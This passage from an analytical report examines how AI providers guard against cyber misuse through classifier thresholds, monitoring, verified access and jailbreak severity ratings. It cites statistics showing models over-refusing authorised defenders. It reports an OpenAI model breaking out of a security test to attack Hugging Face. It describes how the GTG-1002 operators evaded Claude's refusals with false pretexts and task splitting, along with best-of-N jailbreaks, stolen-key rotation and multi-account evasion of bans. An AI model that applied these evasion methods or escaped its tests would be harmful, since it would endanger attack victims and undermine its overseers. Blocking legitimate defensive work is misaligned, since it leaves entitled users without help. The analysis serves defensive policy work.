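Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a "safety margin". A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic sets this threshold below the point where requests start to become dangerous, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin helps the classifier miss fewer harmful requests. It also means that a jailbreak that shifts a request's score only slightly is likely to unlock something inside the margin, which is probably harmless.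 The system card adds that Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner.

Fable 5 also has an unusual rule about finding vulnerabilities. Defenders depend on this work, so Anthropic aimed to block only "high-uplift" finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The reasoning is that if many models can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, so it is better to let Fable 5's users find and fix it.

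This rule turns the third premise of the 2015 argument, that attackers can get equivalents elsewhere, into a criterion for what to block. Because it blocks only what is unavailable elsewhere, it can't be criticised for denying defenders what attackers already have. But it also denies defenders the flaws they are least likely to find by other means. How much that matters depends on whether some attackers have better tools than the public does, as a well-funded intelligence agency may. The rule is probably also hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until somebody has found it, and what is available elsewhere changes with every new model a competitor releases.

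### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI combines the same safeguards in different proportions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and later detection of misuse from records. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations, as Anthropic's probe does. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more effort into the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the progress. OpenAI notes in the system card that it built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to score badly.

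OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse at two levels of strictness. The model turns down a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The stricter behavior is trained into the weights, but the service controls when it applies, so this safeguard belongs partly to each of the two kinds. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, which switches to a different model, OpenAI's adjustment changes how the same model responds to different people.

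The two companies set similar limits for ordinary users. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and both companies reserve fuller capability for users they have checked. OpenAI also warned customers that its safety checks would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

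### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it blocks someone, because attackers are rare among people who ask about security. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones (5% of 999,000). Of 50,940 blocks, about 2% are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then

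$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is one in a thousand, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. For half the blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the classifier could flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests, a fiftyfold improvement.

The provider can also move the threshold without improving the classifier. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows the same system at four threshold settings.

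| Setting | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 15%) | 999 | 1 | 149,850 | 0.7% |
| Starting point (99%, 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Looser (90%, 0.5%) | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Loosest (70%, 0.1%) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Each tightening blocks more legitimate requests than the last for every additional malicious request it stops. Moving from the loosest setting to the next stops 200 more malicious requests and blocks about 20 more legitimate ones for each. The following step blocks about 500 legitimate requests for each additional malicious request stopped, and the final step blocks 11,100. A wide safety margin means operating near the top of this table.

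That may still be the right choice. If a wrong block means a user loses two minutes and gets a slightly worse answer from another model, while a missed request occasionally helps somebody shut down a hospital, then thousands of wrong blocks for each correct one could be justified. The 2% figure shows that nearly all the people the safeguard inconveniences are innocent, but not that the threshold is in the wrong place.

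The base rate of malicious requests differs between groups of users. Among accounts already under suspicion, perhaps one request in ten is malicious, and there 69% of the starting classifier's blocks would be correct. This is a good reason to be stricter with such accounts, as OpenAI is, and more lenient with users whose identity the provider has verified.

The other is that wrong blocks cluster by subject, so a web developer may never see one while a malware analyst sees several in a morning. If each request instead had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, someone who sent 40 requests in a session would have an 87% chance of at least one wrong block. Because of this clustering, general measures of over-refusal are of little use for judging how often security work is wrongly blocked. Anthropic found that Fable 5, accessed through the API, refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive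 prompts, though those prompts covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy and were not a sample of security work.

### The overbreadth of 2015 inside the product

The 2015 complaint that the export controls treated a technique as a sign of bad intent also applies to classifiers and trained refusals. Linder and colleagues write that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. They give four requests about one private body of code. The first asks the model to check the code for syntax errors, and the second asks it to look for common security flaws. The third also asks it to write an exploit for anything it finds, and the fourth adds searching the internet for vulnerable targets and attacking them. The fourth is plainly an attack, unlike the first. The second could be an ordinary audit or the first step of a break-in, and the third is how a tester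 would prove that a flaw matters.

Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore the stated purpose of a request, since an attacker can make one up, and weigh five properties of the request itself: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. Like the Wassenaar definition, this tests technical content, but it has the advantage of counting the last two properties in the request's favour. The 2013 Wassenaar wording took no account of benefits to defence. The proposal leaves each company to decide how to weigh the five properties.

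The best measurements of the burden on defenders come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Scale AI, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 on 2,390 single requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request came from an authorised defender.

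Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's settings), 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis.

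The models more often refused students who said they were authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that included a phrase such as "blue team", the usual term for defenders, and 11.6% for requests without one. Campbell and colleagues then had the phrases removed and the rest of each request left intact, and the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreak attempts, in which such claims are common.

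The study also offers evidence of what models learn from refusal training. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different kinds of information and scored the predictions on a scale from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. Predictions based on suspicious words and claims of permission scored 0.572, while those based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. So the models had learned to avoid a range of related meanings rather than simply a list of forbidden words, and a good deal of defensive work falls within that range.

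These numbers probably overstate the problem because of how the study counted refusals. A program searched each answer for signs of refusal, including the phrases "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", but a helpful answer about hardening a server might well contain either one. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted half as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The models date from 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the cyber classifiers described above, so the study is mainly evidence about trained refusal.

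The finding about authorisation is harder to explain away because it held up in the rewording test. A model that believes every claim of permission protects nobody, and Anthropic treats credulity as a fault. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Models should give such claims no weight either way, but the models in the study counted them against users, which penalised honest users for explaining themselves.

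### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The problem arose during a real attack in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. It stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to run AI models over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done.

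Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial services, which it did not name. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and exploit payloads, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Forlini (2026) reported the switch in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face added that running the model itself kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving its systems. It advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it.

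This work was benign by Anthropic's published categories, which list log analysis, incident response and malware analysis among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. Whichever providers were involved, the case shows that a safeguard can behave very differently from a sensible description of what it should do, because a log full of attack commands looks very much like an attack.

In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) drew a general argument from the episode. The "safety penalty" is the time that defenders lose when a model refuses to take apart malware or explain an exploit and an analyst has to do it by hand. Attackers don't lose this time, since they can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or remove the refusals from one. Bianco accepts that the lost time was justified when hosted models were far ahead of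 the alternatives. He argues that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap while the safeguards on hosted models have tightened. He says security teams should measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback whose limits they control.

The Hugging Face case supports only part of this. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the company's response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its own account and says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The attacker is also a poor example of a criminal seeking out an unrestricted model, because it was an OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test, with its safeguards switched off for the exercise. Hugging Face did not know what had powered the attack when it published its disclosure. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident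 is as much evidence of what such models do without safeguards as of how safeguards hinder defenders.

The block still hindered defenders. Hugging Face could switch quickly to an open-weight model because running such models is its business, but Bianco points out that most organisations could not have done so. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, took a similar position in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Her complaint was that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the block.

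### How quickly a provider can correct its mistakes

Developers reply that a threshold is easy to change. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that false positives would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce them as it refined the safeguards. Export rules take much longer to change. The United States put the revised intrusion software entries into law nearly eight years after the Wassenaar members adopted the original ones.

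Anthropic's record since June supports much of the reply. It began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which lifted much of the restriction on high-uplift finding after twelve weeks. It also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 had a similar margin in biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

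Tightening the safeguards took less time than loosening them. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a classifier against one reported way around the safeguards in less than three weeks, accepting more wrong blocks in routine coding. Given the incentives, one would expect a gap between three weeks and twelve. A missed attack can bring a government order or a scandal, while wrong blocks do a little harm to each of thousands of users. Providers have some reason to loosen their rules because customers can leave, but they can set those rules without first inviting public comments on a draft, a step that BIS took in 2015.

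The errors do not shrink steadily with time, because each gain in capability gives the provider a reason to widen the margin again. Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, so Anthropic again chose a wide margin, and the model's classifiers still trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

A correction within three weeks is very fast by the standards of export law, but it wouldn't help a company whose network is under attack tonight. Tuning only moves a system from one row to another in a table like the one above. A more accurate classifier would improve every row, but only where the text contains some clue to who is asking. If the intruder in July had submitted the same log of commands to find out why a step had failed, a classifier that saw only the log would have given it the same score as Hugging Face's submission.

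## Usage monitoring and verified access

Usage monitoring means judging an account over time, whereas a classifier judges one conversation. The provider can check which account sent a request, what that account asked for previously and how often the classifiers have blocked it. Verified access adds to this record by requiring customers to show who they are and what work they do before the provider gives them a model's fuller cyber capability.

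Some attacks are visible only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many people have good reason to ask any one of these questions. A person who asks all of them may be planning a break-in, or may have been hired to prevent one, so the pattern justifies a closer look but proves little.

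Attacks on the safeguards can also be spread across many prompts. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites such attacks as a reason for storing conversations.

### What providers keep and who reads it

OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for customers who use its models through the API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. According to OpenAI, the logs may contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier results, and it normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If an attack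 lasts several months, the companies may therefore delete the text from its early stages before the attack ends, unless that text was flagged at the time.

Software does nearly all the reading of users' conversations. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under the 30-day rule, and that a small set of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled route, for example after a flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. A separate threat intelligence team investigates the serious cases and may ban accounts, warn victims and pass information to the authorities and other companies.

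*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic compares the attackers it finds. The paper scores 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score is out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible damage. The clearest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Only 54 accounts used the model for this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

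The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Because every account in the sample was already banned, the study can't show how many honest penetration testers, who also move laterally through networks, would have scored as high.

### Customers exempt from retention

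Many businesses have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or answers after processing them. This arrangement, called zero data retention, appeals to banks, law firms and drug companies, which must follow strict rules about who may see certain material. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider has no stored requests to compare it with.

Anthropic withdrew the option for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. In a risk report that August, it called 30-day retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, and said the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it.

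OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another method, called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations and report only the category and severity of any alert to OpenAI, which decides whether to act. A customer who disagrees can share the underlying text to support an appeal.

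In September Anthropic announced something similar, designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan in which the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account and flags go straight to the customer's own staff, with no need for anyone at Anthropic to review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the 30-day rule, adds that eligible customers may meanwhile use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for internal business. So Anthropic has temporarily waived, for some business customers, a requirement that it called essential in August. NSO's record with its own large customers would lead one to expect this kind of commercial pressure.

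Sending flags to the customer works well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants the thief caught, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. NSO's audit log had the same weakness, since the company could inspect it only with the customer's permission. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's exemption to investigate severe risks, but it promises written notice beforehand, which would also alert a guilty customer.

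A biology case from May 2026 shows how the exemption can help people avoid scrutiny. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent their requests through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through zero-retention partners.

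### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's model Claude, working through the coding tool Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

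The operators got round Claude's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and claiming the work was defensive testing. They also built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude had no access to the plan connecting them, which stayed in the framework.

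In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. Its human operators spent only two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the break-in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected, in mid-September 2025, because it was sustained. At its peak the group was sending several requests a second, faster than a human operator could type, and a provider can see that only by looking at requests together. Counting attack techniques would not have singled the group out. Guru and colleagues found that it used 30, compared with a median of 16 among the banned accounts, but that several low-risk accounts used more.

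Anthropic's report gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the group operated before anyone noticed. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and authorities. The delay was long enough for a handful of intrusions to succeed. At one technology company, Claude searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value.

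The bans could not recover stolen data or close the back doors that Claude had installed. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so by then the warnings probably mattered more than the bans. The group also kept its framework, which relied mostly on free penetration-testing tools and could presumably be connected to another model.

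Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites independent analysts who stressed that the tools were unsophisticated and that what was new was the coordination and volume. This fits Anthropic's account of why the individual requests raised so little suspicion.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and several of them resemble GTG-1002. A Russian espionage operation planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. The operation also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

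None of the cyberattacks in the report used Fable or the Mythos models. This is weak evidence that their safeguards work, since Anthropic can count only the misuse it found. The behaviour of the Chinese developer Zhipu is better evidence. Anthropic saw Zhipu try to copy Fable's cyber skills by training on its answers, then give up and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards thus deterred a capable opponent, but it then got what it wanted from other models.

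The 2026 cases also show that attackers can exploit another customer's good record. Many used stolen API keys, the secret codes by which a provider recognises a customer's software. A stolen key gives a criminal free computing power and something to sell, and it makes the criminal's activity appear under the legitimate customer's name. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They could go from a single stolen login token to control of a victim's entire cloud environment in roughly three hours.

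A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated the keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

Resellers cause a different problem by opening accounts under false names and selling access to people whom the provider has banned or does not serve. Anthropic found one account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. The provider can learn little about any one customer from the history of such an account. An attack may go unnoticed among other customers' harmless requests, and the combined requests of two harmless customers may look like the work of one suspicious user.

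Bans do not discourage a reseller with enough accounts. The Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now requires proof of identity when it sees signs of resale, and bans accounts that do not supply it.

### Why repeated attempts make identity matter

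Safeguards depend heavily on a provider's ability to recognise repeated attempts by the same person. Suppose each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier. If the attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance that the classifier blocks all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%.

Now suppose the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts. The attacker fails only if the first ten attempts are all blocked, which happens 90.4% of the time, so the chance of success falls to about 10%. If the attacker has twenty accounts, however, the provider has to block 200 attempts before the last account closes, and the chance of success is back at 87%. In general, if *s* is the share of attempts that slip through, *b* the number of blocked attempts that closes an account and *k* the number of accounts, then

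$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-s)^{kb}$$

Many attacks need more than one forbidden answer. The right-hand column of the table gives the chance of getting at least three, assuming the attacker can combine answers from different accounts.

| Situation | At least one success | At least three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts, no bans | 87% | 32% |
| One account, closed after ten blocks | 10% | 0.02% |
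| Twenty accounts, each closed after ten blocks | 87% | 33% |
| Twenty accounts that the provider links and closes together after ten blocks in all | 10% | 0.02% |

Bans are far more effective against a task that requires several successes, but an attacker with twenty unlinked accounts cancels the whole benefit. The provider can counter this by linking accounts, for instance through shared payment details or network addresses, or by making each new identity expensive. In this example, an attacker needs between ten and eleven accounts on average for one success, which costs about $21 at $2 an account. If every account required an identity that cost $300 to fake or steal, one success would cost more than $3,000. A reseller lowers the price again by spreading the cost of its accounts over many buyers.

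Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each block, and a prompt that has worked once will often work again, so the example understates what a skilled attacker can do. It overstates the danger from someone who sends near-copies of a prompt that the classifier reliably blocks, because if one copy fails, the others usually will too. Automatic bans would also affect defenders, whose work classifiers often block by mistake. If a classifier wrongly blocked 5% of an analyst's requests, the analyst would reach ten blocks after about 200 requests, which may be a few days' work. A provider therefore needs some way to recognise honest users as well as returning attackers.

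### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reasoning with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone planning a repair or an attack. OpenAI checks the person making the request because the purpose can't be determined from the wording alone.

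On 14 April, OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company also added higher tiers. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work, including reverse engineering programs without their source code.

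OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI says an individual needs an eligible paid plan, a verified identity and hardware security keys, which make an approved account harder to steal. An organisation has to describe its security work and intended use. Members get fewer refusals, but they may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI still forbids stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

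The duties increase with the level of access. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, summarised by TechInformed, lists legal attestations, basic security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can block more requests, cut a user's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower tier or remove access altogether. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, a customer must also cover third-party claims arising from misuse of its approved credentials, without the usual limits on its liability.

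The application form in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請* concedes that the company does not expect these checks to prevent every misuse.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Access was "invitation-only", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by WaveSpeed.

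By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. The European Union and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea said they had access. In November Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line, was still available only to approved partners. Defenders outside the project can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which allows some of the riskier dual-use work on the company's other models.

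OpenAI argues in its action plan against limiting access to a small approved list, because attackers already use AI and capable tools should therefore reach as many trusted defenders as possible. Anthropic's caution makes more sense if a single leak of access could do great harm. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's misuse report tried to gain such access by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it was after.

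Both schemes leave people out. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run such tools, and OpenAI proposes to reach them through security contractors. But OpenAI bars members from extending their access to third-party customers or using it in products they sell. A contractor can apparently test a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, but can't build the same access into a service the hospital runs itself.

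Verified access may also come too late for companies that apply only after an attack has begun. OpenAI's scheme was five months old when Hugging Face was locked out of commercial models in July, so the complaint that no leading provider offered responders a verified route was somewhat too strong. But OpenAI reviews each application before enabling access, and a company with intruders on its network may not be able to wait.

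### The objection that this is private licensing

Critics can fairly call this export licensing by private companies. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes selective access as "a new power center in cybersecurity" and reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get access. Apart from the US government's own list of approved Mythos 5 users, the companies decide which defenders get the strongest tools. They also have commercial interests in the outcome. OpenAI, for example, offers a code-scanning product, so some of the security vendors it vets may be its competitors. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* similarly complains that Anthropic sets Fable 5's safeguards for security teams around the world "without any real public governance structure".

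OpenAI publishes a checklist for individuals, but for organisations it lists only general factors, such as risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A rejected company could hardly use these to show that the decision was wrong. An outsider would have even less basis for challenging Anthropic's choice of whom to invite.

The options for appeal are uneven. A customer using Private Safety Processing can contest an enforcement decision by sharing the relevant text, but an individual may find it harder. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a verified user describes losing access in July 2026 because of a lapsed subscription and then getting stuck when trying to verify again. OpenAI's email had said to contact support about errors, but support said it could not override the result. This is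 one person's account of what may be a software fault, but it shows how a user can remain locked out when no one they can reach has the authority to correct a mistake.

Neither company has to invite public comments on its terms, as BIS did in 2015. But a company's refusal has a narrower effect than a government's, since the applicant can still use the ordinary model or try a competitor. This difference matters less when only two or three companies have models this capable and all of them are cautious.

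Defenders of verified access reply that it lets a provider judge the user, whereas the 2013 definition of intrusion software could not distinguish between users. This answers the complaint about overbreadth well, because a provider that knows who the tester is can allow the exploit. An exporter using the 2021 licence exception judges the buyer before the item leaves, but OpenAI can keep checking users after approving them and can withdraw approval the same day.

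Knowing who users are is still a poor guide to what they will do. One hacker in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. Those rewards would look like a record of defensive work. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, and one had interned at a security company.

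Identity checks can be hijacked. The group that attacked the thirty AI companies also ran fake verification pages that passed a victim's details to the real service. The victim completed a genuine check, and the group took over the verified session. The provider then has to rely on monitoring to notice that an approved user has started behaving like someone else, and the exemptions from retention make this harder.

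The reply also does not address accountability. Even a provider that distinguishes security testers from attackers much better than the 2013 definition of intrusion software does may still owe rejected applicants an explanation and an appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer both without new technology, although disclosing very precise criteria would help impostors prepare their applications.

This access can be revoked, which is a greater risk for governments that come to rely on it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, while nearly every country depends on a few foreign companies and their governments for it. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in case they lose it.

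## How far jailbreaks undo the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anyone with an ordinary account can try one, without the stolen key or false name used in attacks on identity checks. Testers have found jailbreaks of some sort for every leading model, and sceptics conclude that hosting a model gives its provider no real control over it. Whether they are right depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks and how long it keeps working.

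### What a jailbreak can unlock

Some jailbreaks defeat only one of a provider's safeguards. After an AI researcher posted a demonstration against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the demonstration was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, but the company said this did not disable its classifiers, which run separately. Defining a jailbreak this way suits Anthropic, but the technical point is right. To misuse the whole product, an attacker has to get past both the model's trained refusals and the service-side classifiers without making the model much worse at the task.

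Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it from one task to the next.

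Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, because a real intrusion takes many steps. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

The word "exponentially" is only right if a block costs the attacker the progress made so far. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 50% chance of getting past the safeguards (the numbers are invented). If every block sends the attacker back to the first step, the attack takes about 2.1 million attempts on average. If the attacker can simply retry the blocked step, it takes 40. In general, for *n* steps and a chance *q* of getting through at each attempt,

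$$\text{attempts with restarts} = \frac{q^{-n}-1}{1-q}, \qquad \text{attempts with retries} = \frac{n}{q}$$

Most real cases probably fall between the two figures. An attacker is closer to the first if the provider closes accounts after repeated blocks, and closer to the second if the same account can continue in a new conversation. An attacker with a universal jailbreak hardly needs retries, because the same prompt works at every step.

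### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams have a standard system for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but had no equivalent for jailbreaks. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
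| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

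Adding the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

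Capability gain counts for more than the other axes, because a score of zero on it ends the scoring. A jailbreak that is public, effortless and effective on every task still rates CJS-0 if attackers can get everything it unlocks elsewhere. Unreliable output also lowers the score. If a model produces ten exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still needs that expertise.

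Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs, which became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be high, so the other axes would count too. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level, which the draft allows when the output is a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same finding, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

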